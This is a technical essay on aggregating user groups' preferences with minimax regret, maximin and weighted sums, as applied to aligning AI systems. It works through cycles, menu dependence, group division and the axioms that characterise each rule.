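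Minimax regret can't produce a cycle with only two groups. Suppose policy $x$ is better for A by $a$ and policy $y$ is better for B by $b$. The largest regret is $b$ under $x$ and $a$ under $y$, so minimax regret picks $x$ when $b < a$, which is exactly when $x$ has the higher total utility. If neither group prefers $y$ and at least one prefers $x$, then $x$ has both the lower maximum regret and the higher total utility. So with two groups, minimax regret between two policies always agrees with total utility, which can't cycle because each policy has a single total. With three groups, two of them can lose under the same policy, and minimax regret ignores the smaller loss. The losses of 2 and 1 under X add up to the loss of 3 under Y, so total utility is tied, but minimax regret prefers X.

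Even with two groups, the agreement can end when a third policy joins the menu, as it did when R became available.

Cycles matter to a developer who tests each new version of a system against the current one and keeps the winner. Starting from X, the developer could switch to Z, then to Y, then back to X. If the developer compares two policies and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the outcome. Switching can even leave everyone worse off. Suppose every group permanently loses 0.4 with each switch. Switching from X to Z then has a largest regret of 2.4, against 2.6 for staying with X, so a developer following the rule still switches. The same is true of the next two switches, after which the developer is back at X and every group has lost 1.2.

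Maximin and weighted sums with fixed weights avoid cycles because they score each policy independently of the others. Minimax regret also avoids cycles within any single menu. With X, Y and Z all available, every benchmark is 3 and all three policies tie with a largest regret of 3. But the designer then has to decide which policies to compare at once. Because pairwise comparisons don't give a single ranking, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes minimax regret by the policies it selects from each menu.

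Other ways of comparing regrets in pairs also lead to cycles. *Transitive regret* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2011) studies one decision maker who knows the probabilities of the states and compares two options' outcomes in each state. It proves that such regret-based preferences are transitive only if they amount to maximising expected utility. (Their *Errata* restates a preliminary step after a 2024 counterexample showed that it fails for incomplete preferences.) *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2021) adds that when regret is averaged using the probabilities, any departure from expected utility produces a cycle with the same rotating pattern as X, Y and Z.

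The 2011 theorem also applies to groups if population shares replace probabilities. A pairwise rule that responds continuously to how many people lose each amount must then cycle, unless it is equivalent to summing some fixed function of each person's utility. The theorem does not cover minimax regret, because minimax regret ignores group sizes, but the example above shows that it also cycles.

### Making decisions separately or together

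A policy may combine several smaller decisions. Anderson and Zachary give an example with two identical projects and two scenarios. If we treat the scenarios as user groups A and B, each project is a measure that takes 3 from A and gives 4 to B.

| Measures adopted | Change for A | Change for B | Regret of A | Regret of B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| One | −3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
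| Both | −6 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A designer who uses minimax regret and considers either measure alone will adopt it, because adopting it leaves A 3 short and rejecting it leaves B 4 short. If the designer considers both together, they will adopt exactly one, even though the measures are identical and neither changes the effect of the other.

This can be justified when the scenarios are groups, though it is odd for a single planner. A has already lost something from the first measure, which may be a reason not to ask A to give up more. The difference grows with the number of measures. With seven, a designer who considers each measure separately adopts them all and leaves A 21 short, while one who considers them together adopts four and leaves each group 12 short.

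Maximin can behave the same way. In Anderson and Zachary's numbers, B starts 8 below A, so the lowest utility is −8 with no measures, −4 with one and −6 with both. Maximin therefore also adopts exactly one, though it would adopt either measure if that were the only decision. An unweighted sum adopts both however the designer groups the decisions, because each measure adds 1 to the total.

Adding up rewards makes it possible to train a language model one prompt at a time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which the developer maximises a learned reward averaged over prompts, minus a penalty for straying from the original model. If nothing limits how the model's responses can vary between prompts, the best overall policy combines the best policy for each prompt. Minimax regret doesn't work this way, because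 minimising the largest regret on each prompt separately could repeatedly disadvantage the same group.

Anderson and Zachary's next example has three measures and three scenarios, again read here as groups:

| Measure | Change for A | Change for B | Change for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Y | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | −3 | 2 |

The designer can adopt any combination of policies, and their effects add up. If Z is unavailable, under minimax regret the designer adopts X and Y, which leaves no group more than 1 short of the best it could get. If Z is available, C could get 4 from Y and Z together, so adopting X and Y would leave C 3 short. Adopting Y alone leaves no group more than 2 short, so the designer drops X. The designer doesn't adopt Z, but making it available leaves A and B each 1 worse off and C 1 better off.

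This is another case of menu dependence, and it would be harder to notice than the one involving R. On its own, Z gives C no more than Y does. It raises C's benchmark only in combination with Y, so a designer who checks proposals one at a time could easily miss the effect. Maximin and weighted sums avoid the problem, because Z doesn't change what any combination of X and Y gives each group.

Measuring shortfalls from the median option helped against extreme proposals, but it doesn't prevent this. When the effects of measures are additive, every combination has an opposite made up of the measures it leaves out, and the two lie equally far on either side of the midpoint for each group, so the median equals the mean. Anderson and Zachary give a further example in which an unadopted project changes the choice even when shortfalls are measured from the mean.

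### Copying and dividing groups

Listing the same group twice doesn't change the choice under minimax regret or maximin, because repeating a number in a list doesn't change the largest or smallest one. It can change the choice under a sum that weights every listed group equally. If B appears twice in the opening example, P's total becomes 22 and Q's becomes 23, so the choice switches from P to Q. This doesn't happen if groups are weighted by their number of people, since each copy then carries half of B's original weight.

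For a single decision maker, the question is whether splitting a state of the world into two identical states should affect the choice. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied rules for such decisions through their axioms. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, traces back to Milnor's work the requirement that such splitting make no difference, and proves that this requirement conflicts with four other plausible ones.

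His proof works equally well for groups. Suppose one option gives two groups (2, 1) and another gives them (1, 2). If the rule treats the groups alike, the options tie. If the second group is then listed as two identical halves, the options become (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), and they should still tie. Now add a third option, (2, 2, 1), which is (1, 2, 2) with the first and last entries swapped, so those two should tie as well. By transitivity, (2, 1, 1) ties with (2, 2, 1), although the latter is better for one half-group and worse for nobody.

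The other assumption is that adding an option doesn't change how the rule ranks the existing ones. Minimax regret violates this. It can also tie two options when one is worse for some groups and better for none. Maximin can produce such ties too, but adding an option doesn't change how it ranks the others. A sum with equal weights satisfies every requirement except that splitting a group should not change the ranking.

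When the choice is across user groups, a designer can also reject one of the proof's requirements. The proof swaps a whole group with half of one as if they were equally important. Someone who knows nothing about how likely different states are may have no reason to object to the swap, but a designer can count the people in each group. A sum weighted by population doesn't treat the swap as neutral, and it satisfies the other four requirements.

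Copying a group doesn't affect minimax regret, but adding near-copies of a response to the training data might. Halpern and colleagues explain that when people disagree, the usual way of learning rewards from comparisons can give different scores if the data include several near-copies of the same response. If a designer uses those scores as utilities, the near-copies can change the regrets.

Dividing a group whose members want different things can directly change what minimax regret picks. Suppose B consists of two equally large halves, whose average utilities are the same as B's in the opening example:

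| Policy | Utility for A | Utility for B1 | Utility for B2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Q | 7 | 8 | 8 | 3 |

B's averages are still 6 and 8, but the choice moves from P to Q because P leaves B1 6 short.

Dividing a group can never reduce the largest regret under any policy. If $h$ stands for the parts of a group, and the averages are weighted by the size of each part, then

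$$\operatorname{avg}_h \max_{y} u_h(y) \;\ge\; \max_{y} \operatorname{avg}_h u_h(y).$$

The left side is the average benchmark when each part can have a different favourite policy, and the right side is the benchmark when they must share one. Subtracting the group's average utility under a policy from both sides shows that the average regret of the parts is at least the regret of the whole group, so at least one part has at least that much regret. Dividing a group can change which policy is chosen, because it may raise the largest regret more under one policy than under another.

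Dividing a group can also change which policy maximin picks. In the opening example it picks Q, under which A gets 7. But if A consists of two halves that get 4 and 10 under Q, and 10 each under P, the lowest utility is 4 under Q and 6 under P, so maximin picks P. The division doesn't change a population-weighted sum, because the two halves together contribute as much as the whole group did.

Some of this sensitivity is useful. B's average of 6 under P hid the fact that half of its members get only 2, and a designer who cares about large individual losses should want to know that. But this argument sets no limit on how finely to divide the groups. Gustafsson considers treating two states as different whenever some possible option would have different outcomes in them, and notes that this would probably create a huge number of states. Applied to people, the same principle would put almost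 every user in a separate group, and one user's regret could then determine the policy for everyone.

Researchers often find groups by clustering data, and the boundaries can be uncertain. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) tests between two and six groups and settles on three. The three clusters are poorly separated, with a silhouette score of only 0.199 out of a maximum of 1. They also match the known groups only partly, with an agreement score of 0.443, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper presents this as enough support for three groups and attributes the blurred boundaries to differences of style rather than meaning. Under minimax regret, moving a few users across such a boundary could change which group has the largest regret.

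Dividing users into more groups also leaves less data for each group. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) varies the number of user clusters from 1 to 50 on a set of film ratings. The measured disparity between clusters is smallest with 20 clusters and rises at 30 or more, which the paper attributes to too little data in each cluster. Brodkey and colleagues allow groups to overlap, so a user can belong to both a language group and an age group. Separating users by every combination of $K$ such memberships could create as many as $2^K$ groups, or 1,024 when $K$ is 10. The main term in their error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sampled users in a group, so it is about ten times larger for a group with a hundredth as many sampled users.

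Small samples can also bias regret upwards, because a benchmark is the highest of several estimated utilities and random errors tend to push the highest estimate up. A designer using minimax regret could therefore choose a policy to suit the group with the least data.

### Leaving a group out

Anderson and Zachary construct an example with three projects and five scenarios in which removing any one scenario changes the decision. The costs of the projects add up, and minimax regret chooses which combination to adopt. With groups in place of scenarios, the results are:

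| Group left out | Measures adopted | Largest regret among the groups counted |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9 |
| A | X and Y | 6 |
| B | X, Y and Z | 6 |
| C | X and Z | 8 |
| D | Y | 4 |
| E | Z | 8 |

The menu is the same in every row, so the benchmarks of the remaining groups don't change. Leaving out B changes the rule's choice from adopting nothing to adopting everything, which would give B a regret of 10.

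Maximin can be just as sensitive to which groups are counted. Adding a suitable constant to each group's utilities makes all five benchmarks equal, and maximin then leads to the same choices as minimax regret. An equally weighted sum also leads to different choices, with measure X rejected when all five groups are counted but adopted when A is left out. In a population-weighted sum, a small group has little weight, so leaving it out can reverse only a close decision, whereas a group of any size can be decisive under minimax regret and maximin.

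In other cases most groups have no influence on the choice. Suppose a designer is choosing how cautious a system should be on a scale from 0 to 1, and each group's regret grows as the system moves away from the setting that group prefers. At the setting that minimises the largest regret, a group that wants more caution and a group that wants less typically have equal regret, because otherwise a small move towards the group with more regret would lower the maximum. These two groups determine the setting, and removing all the others would not change it.

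Anderson and Zachary prove a general version for a convex menu described by $n$ continuous variables. In a convex menu, any point between two available policies is also available. They assume that each set of scenarios has a single best policy and that, for each scenario, the policies with regret below any given level form a convex set. Then some set of at most $n+1$ scenarios gives the same choice as the full set. The proof uses only the regret functions, so it also holds for groups. The five-group example exceeds this limit of four because its measures are all or nothing, so its menu isn't convex.

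This result can be much more informative about AI systems when there are few variables. If a designer chooses a lottery over $m$ fixed policies, there are only $m-1$ free probabilities, so under the same conditions at most $m$ groups determine the outcome. But if the designer can adjust billions of parameters, a limit of $n+1$ groups rules out almost nothing, and the conditions may not hold.

The effect appeared in British electricity planning. National Grid's 2015 report considered 19 scenarios for the winter of 2019–20 and recommended securing 47.8 gigawatts of generating capacity. Anderson and Zachary show that the two most extreme scenarios alone determine that figure. The planners had avoided assigning probabilities to the scenarios, but their recommendation depended heavily on which extremes they included.

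Maximin has this problem too, since the theorem covers costs as well as regrets. A weighted sum generally avoids it, because every group with a positive weight can affect the total.

Anderson and Zachary suggest working with a structured set of scenarios to reduce the influence of a few extremes. In one version, the designer must first decide which weights to allow, then choose the policy whose largest weighted average regret under those weights is smallest. In the example where B is divided, the designer could require its two halves to have equal weight. The largest weighted average regret is then 3 under both P and Q, so they tie, whereas the ordinary rule clearly favours Q.

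### Changing the units

In the opening example, doubling B's utilities changed the choice from P to Q, as would any multiplier above 1.5. Maximizing the plain sum of utilities changes the choice at the same multiplier, as it must with two groups and two policies.

Maximin's choice can also change, but in the opposite direction. It originally picks Q, where the lowest utility is 7 rather than 6. After B's utilities double, P gives the groups 10 and 12 while Q gives them 7 and 16, so maximin switches to P. Doubling B's utilities gives its losses more weight under minimax regret and the sum. But it also makes B appear better off, so A has the lowest utility under both policies and maximin picks the one that is better for A.

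Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, note that people's costs may not be comparable because the costs may be hard to measure, people may value the same thing differently, or they may misreport their costs to get a better result. One alternative is to multiply the groups' gains over a fixed reference outcome. If that outcome gives everyone zero, P scores 60 and Q scores 56. Doubling B's utilities doubles both scores, so P stays ahead, but the result depends on the reference outcome chosen.

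Even small differences in how carefully people compare responses can inflate a group's estimated utilities enough to change the choice. In the standard model used to learn utilities from comparisons, the logarithm of the odds that someone picks the better response is proportional to the difference in utility. Suppose two groups care equally about the difference between a pair of responses, but the second group reads more carefully and picks the better one 82% of the time, while the first picks it 73% of the time. The model estimates the second group's utility difference as about 1.5 times as large. If that group is B and the same factor applies to all its utilities, P and Q are already roughly tied, and slightly more careful answers from B would change the choice to Q.

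## The axioms that characterise minimax regret

In the theory of choice, an axiom is a condition that a rule may satisfy or fail. A characterisation theorem shows that only one rule satisfies a given set of axioms, so anyone who rejects the rule must reject at least one of them. The theorems about minimax regret concern one decision maker who doesn't know the state of the world, so each axiom must be justified again when user groups replace states.

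### What each rule gives up

Milnor proved the earliest of these theorems in his work on games against nature, published as a chapter in 1954. His rules rank the rows of a table. Here the rows are policies and the columns are states or groups. Three of his axioms are enough to distinguish the main rules. *Row adjunction* requires that adding a policy leave the ranking of the others unchanged. *Column linearity* requires that the ranking stay the same when one group's utility rises by the same amount under every policy. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls this "bonus invariance", since a bonus you receive whatever you choose shouldn't affect your choice. *Column duplication* requires that listing a group twice leave the ranking unchanged.

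| Axiom | Equal-weight sum | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction | satisfies | satisfies | fails |
| Column linearity | satisfies | fails | satisfies |
| Column duplication | fails | satisfies | satisfies |

All three rules meet Milnor's other conditions. The ranking is complete and transitive, the labels of policies and groups don't matter (symmetry), a policy that is strictly better for every group ranks higher (strong domination), small enough changes in the numbers don't reverse a strict ranking (continuity), and an even mixture of two tied policies is at least as good as either (convexity).

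No rule can satisfy all three axioms in the table along with ordering, symmetry and strong domination. Milnor proved that, given the last three, row adjunction and column linearity force a rule to rank policies by their equal-weight sum, which fails column duplication. Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and one policy gives them (10, 6) while another gives them (9, 7). Column linearity lets us subtract 9 from both of A's numbers and 6 from both of B's, which leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), and symmetry makes those tie. Any two policies with the same total tie in this way, and strong domination then ranks higher totals above lower ones.

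It takes three groups to show how minimax regret avoids this conclusion. As before, policy X gives the three groups (3, 1, 0) and policy Y gives them (0, 3, 1). Suppose a third policy, W, gives them (1, 3, 0). Swapping groups 1 and 2 turns X into W, so X and W tie when nothing else is available. Swapping groups 1 and 3 turns W into Y, so those two tie as well. Under row adjunction, both ties remain when all three policies are available, so X ties with Y. Minimax regret also produces each tie when only the two tied policies are available. But once X is added to W and Y, group 1 could have had 3, and Y leaves it 3 short while W leaves it only 2 short. W and Y then no longer tie under minimax regret, so the argument doesn't show that X ties with Y.

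Milnor's replacement for row adjunction applies only when an added row is not strictly best in any column. Minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies this replacement along with all the other axioms that minimax regret satisfies.

### How the worst-off group comes to decide everything

The proof for minimax regret is partly based on the proof for maximin, whose premises don't refer to the worst-off. The steps, which Puppe and Schlag (2006) list in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, are easy to follow with utilities of 0 and 1.

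By symmetry, (0, 1) ties with (1, 0). Splitting the second group into two identical halves keeps the tie, by column duplication, so (0, 1, 1) ties with (1, 0, 0). By symmetry, (1, 0, 0) also ties with (0, 0, 1), so (0, 1, 1) ties with (0, 0, 1), even though the first policy satisfies one more group. Similar steps, together with domination, show that only the highest and lowest utilities in a row can matter.

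Convexity removes the highest utility from the ranking, leaving only the lowest. Since (0, 0, 1) ties with (0, 1, 0), the mixture (0, ½, ½) is at least as good as either. Its lowest utility is still 0 and its highest is ½, so halving the highest utility does no harm. Repeating the step reduces the highest utility to ¼, then ⅛, and so on, and by continuity (0, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 1).

Concern for the worst-off group therefore arises indirectly, from ignoring how many groups get each utility together with a preference for mixtures. Someone who doesn't know which state is the true one, or how to count states, might accept this reasoning. It is a strange argument to give the third group, which has lost everything without any other group benefiting.

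### Stoye's axioms

Most theories of choice start from a single ranking of all the options, but minimax regret puts P above Q on one menu and below it on another. Jörg Stoye addressed this in two papers. *Statistical decisions under ambiguity* (Stoye 2011) characterises minimax regret, maximin, Bayesian expected utility and other rules in one framework, in which each menu $M$ has its own ranking. We write $x \succsim_M y$ when $x$ is at least as good as $y$ on menu $M$, and $x \sim_M y$ when they tie.

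Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, worked with choices, which are closer than rankings to what an observer can see. A *choice correspondence* lists the policies chosen from each menu, $C(M)$, with more than one if there is a tie. From the menu of P, Q and R, minimax regret chooses only Q. It also ranks P above R, but the choice correspondence does not record how those two compare on this menu.

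Both settings let the chooser mix policies, so $px + (1-p)z$ stands for using $x$ with probability $p$ and $z$ otherwise. Written for groups, the main axioms are these:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If $u_g(x) \ge u_g(y)$ for every $g$, then $x \succsim_M y$ | A policy at least as good for every group ranks at least as high |
| Menu independence for constant acts | If $k$ and $l$ are constant, $k \succsim_M l$ exactly when $k \succsim_{M'} l$ | The menu never affects the comparison of two policies that each treat all groups equally well |
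| Independence | $x \succsim_M y$ exactly when $px+(1-p)z \succsim_{pM+(1-p)z} py+(1-p)z$ | Mixing every policy on the menu with the same policy $z$ leaves the ranking unchanged |
| Symmetry | If $M'$, $x'$ and $y'$ come from swapping blocks $E$ and $F$ throughout $M$, then $x \succsim_M y$ exactly when $x' \succsim_{M'} y'$ | Two blocks of groups count equally, provided no policy on the menu distinguishes between groups inside a block |
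| Ambiguity aversion | If $x \sim_M y$, then $px+(1-p)y \succsim_M y$ | A mixture of two tied policies is at least as good as either |
| INA | If no policy in $N$ is strictly better for any group than everything in $M$, then $x \succsim_M y$ exactly when $x \succsim_{M \cup N} y$ | Policies that are not strictly best for any group don't affect the ranking of the others |

INA (independence of never strictly optimal alternatives) is another name for Milnor's weakened axiom. With the routine requirements that each ranking be complete, transitive and continuous, and that the chooser not be indifferent between all options, minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies all the axioms.

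For choice correspondences, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* restates independence as $C(pM+(1-p)z) = pC(M)+(1-p)z$. Its version of INA requires $C(M \cup N) \cap M$ to be either $C(M)$ or empty when $N$ meets the condition in the table. The choice may then consist entirely of new policies, but if it includes any old ones, they must be exactly those chosen before. Full IIA requires this for every $N$.

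Stoye found that independence is the axiom that selects minimax regret over maximin. In the opening example, maximin chooses Q over P because the worse-off group gets 7 under Q and 6 under P. Now suppose the chosen policy takes effect only if a fair coin lands heads, and on tails everyone gets a policy $z$ worth 0 to A and 20 to B. The mixtures are worth (5, 13) with P and (3.5, 14) with Q, so maximin switches to P. Minimax regret chooses P both times, because the toss halves every regret and so doesn't change their order.

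### Levelling the benchmarks

The central step in the proof turns minimax regret into maximin. By independence, we can mix the whole menu with any policy, so we choose one that makes all the benchmarks equal. According to Puppe and Schlag, Herman Chernoff used this trick in 1954. Milnor had used column linearity for the same purpose.

With P, Q and R available, A's benchmark is 10 and B's is 11. Mixing every policy half and half with a policy worth 11 to A and 10 to B makes both benchmarks 10.5. With only P and Q available, the benchmarks are 10 and 8, so equalising them takes a different policy, such as one worth 8 to A and 10 to B, which makes both benchmarks 9.

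| Menu | Policy | After mixing, A | After mixing, B | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | P | 10.5 | 8 | 8 |
| P, Q, R | Q | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| P, Q, R | R | 6 | 10.5 | 6 |
| P, Q | P | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| P, Q | Q | 7.5 | 9 | 7.5 |

Maximin applied to the mixed numbers picks Q from the larger menu and P from the smaller one, as minimax regret does with the original numbers. Each group now falls short of a common benchmark by half its regret, so the policy with the highest minimum is the one with the smallest maximum regret. The choice still depends on the menu because the levelling policy changes when R is added.

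In general, let $b_g$ be group $g$'s benchmark and let $z$ give each group $-b_g$. The even mixture of $x$ and $z$ gives group $g$

$$\tfrac12 u_g(x) - \tfrac12 b_g = -\tfrac12 r_g(x),$$

and every benchmark on the mixed menu is 0. No policy with utilities of 0 or less can beat such a benchmark, so INA lets us add all of them at once without disturbing the ranking. Call the resulting menu $M^-$. Whatever menu we started from, we end up on $M^-$, which has one fixed ranking. On $M^-$ the remaining axioms force maximin, by an argument like the one with 0 and 1. Therefore

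$$x \succsim_M y \iff \min_g\big(-\tfrac12 r_g(x)\big) \ge \min_g\big(-\tfrac12 r_g(y)\big) \iff \max_g r_g(x) \le \max_g r_g(y).$$

This is also why results about ordinary rankings are useful for regret. Stoye's paper on choice correspondences describes a "dualism" between choices and preferences that lets researchers use theorems from the older literature.

### Failures of IIA as a sign of ambiguity

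Economists say that a person faces *ambiguity* when they can't settle on one set of probabilities. Stoye's second paper proposes detecting ambiguity from behaviour by identifying it with failures of IIA. For someone with a single set of probabilities, minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected utility, so unchosen options can't affect the choice. If they do affect it, one set of probabilities can't explain the choice.

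*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* applies this idea to a decision maker who has definite beliefs about what data a study will produce but not about the underlying truth. The paper therefore requires IIA for choices whose payoffs depend only on the data, and allows it to fail for other choices. From the choices that depend only on the data, it recovers a single probability distribution over the data.

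For groups, fixed weights take the place of probabilities. A designer who picks P from the menu of P and Q behaves as if a unit of utility for B counted at most 1.5 times as much as a unit for A. If the designer picks Q once R is available, that choice is consistent only with a ratio of at least 1.5. No fixed ratio other than exactly 1.5 explains both choices, so, setting that case aside, we can infer that the designer has no fixed ratio. Stoye's reading carries over to groups this far. But evidence may reduce a person's ambiguity about the world, whereas it can't supply the judgement the designer lacks about how much each group should count.

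### Do the axioms suit groups?

Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, proved theorems about choice under ignorance by treating each state as a person and applying a known result about social choice. In this translation, symmetry between states becomes anonymity between people, and the rule against choosing a dominated option becomes the Pareto principle. His theorems concern lexicographic maximin, which breaks ties between policies by looking at the next-worst-off person. They don't cover minimax regret, because the translation assumes one ranking that holds across menus. Still, his method is a good guide to what each of Stoye's axioms would mean for groups.

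Minimax regret satisfies monotonicity, which requires ranking one policy at least as high as another if every group finds it at least as good. No group seems to have a reason to object to this requirement.

The axiom about constant acts adds almost nothing when user groups take the place of states. For one person, a constant act is a sure thing, such as $10 whatever happens, and choices between sure things reveal the person's utility function. A policy that is equally good for all groups is much rarer, and nobody can recognise one until the groups' utilities are on a common scale. Once they are, monotonicity already determines which of two such policies is better. So the theorem can't produce the interpersonal comparison that a designer needs, because it has to assume one.

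Puppe and Schlag let different states have different possible payoffs, and find that minimax regret is still the only rule satisfying their axioms if the ranges overlap. But if group A's utilities can only be 10, 20 or 25 and group B's only 0 or 1, a rule that ignores B also satisfies all the axioms, and so does one that ignores A. Symmetry is the only axiom that relates utilities in different columns, and it never applies here because A and B have no possible utility in common. This is surprising because minimax regret uses only differences in utility. A designer who thinks utility levels carry no information can shift B's scale until it overlaps with A's, but that is a further assumption about the groups.

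**Symmetry** is the hardest axiom to justify for user groups. In Stoye's version the two blocks need not contain the same number of states, so it does much of what Milnor's column duplication axiom does. Maskin remarks that the duplication axiom captures complete ignorance better than any other on his list, since it makes the choice independent of how finely someone divides up the possibilities. A designer who can count the people in each group is not ignorant in that way. Anonymity between individuals is far more attractive, but it doesn't justify treating groups of unequal size equally.

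We can keep the attractive half of symmetry by allowing swaps of single groups but not of unequal blocks. Every distance in Yu's family then satisfies all the axioms, including INA and independence, because mixing shrinks all regrets in proportion and regrets change only when the benchmark does. At $p=2$, the rule prefers P to Q when both are available, at distances of 2 and 3. If group B is listed three times, P's distance rises to about 3.5 and the rule chooses Q instead, whereas minimax regret is unaffected. Minimax regret therefore differs from the other rules in the family by ignoring how many times a group is listed, which is the part of symmetry that is hardest to justify when the columns are groups.

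Economists have also studied rules that drop symmetry altogether. Takashi Hayashi's *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (2008) characterises a rule that minimises the largest expected regret over a set of probability distributions. As Puppe and Schlag explain, this rule reduces to ordinary minimax regret when the set contains every distribution, and to expected utility when it contains only one. In the group case the distributions become weights on the groups, and the rule is the one Anderson and Zachary suggested for handling extreme scenarios. Stoye's second paper also covers a rule of this form, and its axioms include a further condition that restricts when mixing with a constant act can help.

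*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) also drops that condition and attaches a degree of importance to each distribution. A special case is to multiply each group's regret by a number reflecting its size and minimise the largest result. If B is twice as large as A, we can halve A's regrets and leave B's unchanged. The largest weighted regret is then 2 for P and 1.5 for Q, so Q is chosen even without R. A designer can thus make regret depend on group size and keep nearly all of Stoye's axioms, but IIA still fails unless the set of weights contains only one.

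**Independence** has a simple defence when only one person is affected. If the coin lands tails, the choice makes no difference, so what happens on tails shouldn't affect the plan for heads. The defence is weaker when tails would bring B 20 and A nothing. People who take turns think that a benefit one side has had, or had a good chance of getting, is a reason to favour the other side next time. A designer who accepts independence can't reason this way. The axiom may still suit someone who thinks a language model shouldn't try to correct advantages its users get elsewhere, but the coin-toss argument doesn't establish that view.

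**Ambiguity aversion** becomes a preference for compromise. In Halpern and Leung's running example, a delivery robot has dropped its cupcakes and broken either one or ten. Carrying on is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are, and going back is worth 0 either way. Each action has a largest regret of 10,000. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them is a hedge that reduces the largest expected regret to 5,000.

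A coin toss between P and Q protects the groups only in expectation. If the designer tosses once and then deploys the winner for years, somebody bears the full loss of 2 or 3. If the system draws afresh for every response, each user gets something close to the average, so the draws do produce a compromise. Sprumont (2013) points out in *On relative egalitarianism* that there may also be policies in between that involve no randomness. Sprumont's theorem is directly about people, and it rests mainly on two axioms, Preference for Compromise and Independence of Inessential Expansions, which closely resemble ambiguity aversion and INA. They support a rule that scores each person's best alternative 1 and worst 0, then applies lexicographic maximin to the scores. A score falls short of 1 by the person's regret divided by their range, so the rule minimises the largest proportional regret, with a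 tie-break. A rule close to minimax regret therefore has a foundation in social choice, but it requires putting everyone on the same 0-to-1 scale.

### INA and the menu's worst options

INA is harder to judge than the other axioms. It makes good sense for groups if we see choice as a compromise among their claims, because adding a policy that isn't strictly best for anyone gives nobody a stronger claim than they had. But it is unclear why the best options should affect how the other policies compare when the worst options never do.

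*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) argues for paying attention to both. It borrows an example with five children. Under one option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Counting only who prefers which option gives a four-to-one majority for the extra toys. Comparing the two options with others, such as ones in which a different child dies, shows how little the four have at stake.

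Their replacement for menu independence allows a designer to ignore an option only if, for each person, some mixture of the remaining options is exactly as good. An option can therefore matter if it would be a new best or a new worst for anyone. Together with their other axioms and enough possible alternatives, this leads to a sum of utilities in which each person's best option on the menu counts as 1 and their worst as 0. The example with the children is persuasive when we know only each person's own ranking of options and lotteries. If the designer already has utilities in comparable units, as minimax regret requires, those utilities already include the gap between a toy and a life, and no further options are needed to reveal it.

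Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, measure how far each outcome lies above the worst available one, whereas regret measures how far it falls below the best. Their rule picks the option whose smallest margin above the worst is largest. Puppe and Schlag discuss the same rule under the name "maximin joy". Gulko and Leung keep Stoye's other axioms but replace INA with its mirror image, under which adding an option can matter only if it is strictly worst in some state. The proof mirrors the one for regret, using a mixture that levels the worst outcomes instead of the best.

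They wanted a rule that could explain the *decoy effect*. In an experiment they describe, researchers offered 106 people a choice between $6 and a good pen, and 36% took the pen. The researchers offered another 115 people the same choice plus an unattractive second pen. Only 2% took the second pen, but the share taking the first rose to 46%. Minimax regret can't produce this pattern, because a dominated option is never strictly best in any state, so INA makes it irrelevant.

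Suppose group A's advocates propose a decoy D that gives group A 8 and group B 5. D is worse than P for both groups but better than Q for group A.

| Policy | Utility for A | Utility for B | Largest regret | Smallest margin without D | Smallest margin with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 5 | 3 | – | 0 |

Under maximin safety, P and Q tie until D is added, and then P wins. If the designer can randomise, adding D raises the probability of P from 0.4 to 0.6. Peitler and Schlag's sum also shifts in P's favour, from a tie to a score of 4/3 for P against 1 for Q. Minimax regret picks P with or without D, and adding D doesn't change the regrets of the other policies.

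Gulko and Leung write all these rules in one form. Each picks the option that maximises

$$\min_g \big(u_g(x) - t_g(M)\big),$$

where the anchor $t_g(M)$ is zero for maximin, the group's best available utility for minimax regret, and its worst available utility for maximin safety. They consider INA and its mirror image about equally reasonable, depending on the person and the problem. For user groups who can propose policies, INA has a clear advantage. To move the choice under minimax regret, B's advocates had to find a policy that gave B more than 9, and there might not have been one. Under maximin safety they could answer D with a policy that gives A 6 and B 7, which is worse than Q for everyone, and a bad policy is always easy to find.

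## How minimax regret differs from maximin

In the opening example, maximin picks Q with or without R, because R has no effect on the lowest utilities under P and Q. Adding a policy can change maximin's choice only if maximin picks the new policy, so the rule satisfies both forms of IIA.

But maximin depends on how the groups' utility levels compare, and minimax regret does not. Suppose we add 5 to B's utility under every policy. P now gives the groups 10 and 11, and Q gives them 7 and 13. A is worse off than B under both, so the maximin choice changes from Q to P. B's benchmark also rises by 5, so every regret stays the same.

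| B's utilities | Maximin without R | Maximin with R | Minimax regret without R | Minimax regret with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 lower | Q | Q | P | Q |
| As given | Q | Q | P | Q |
| 5 higher | P | P | P | Q |

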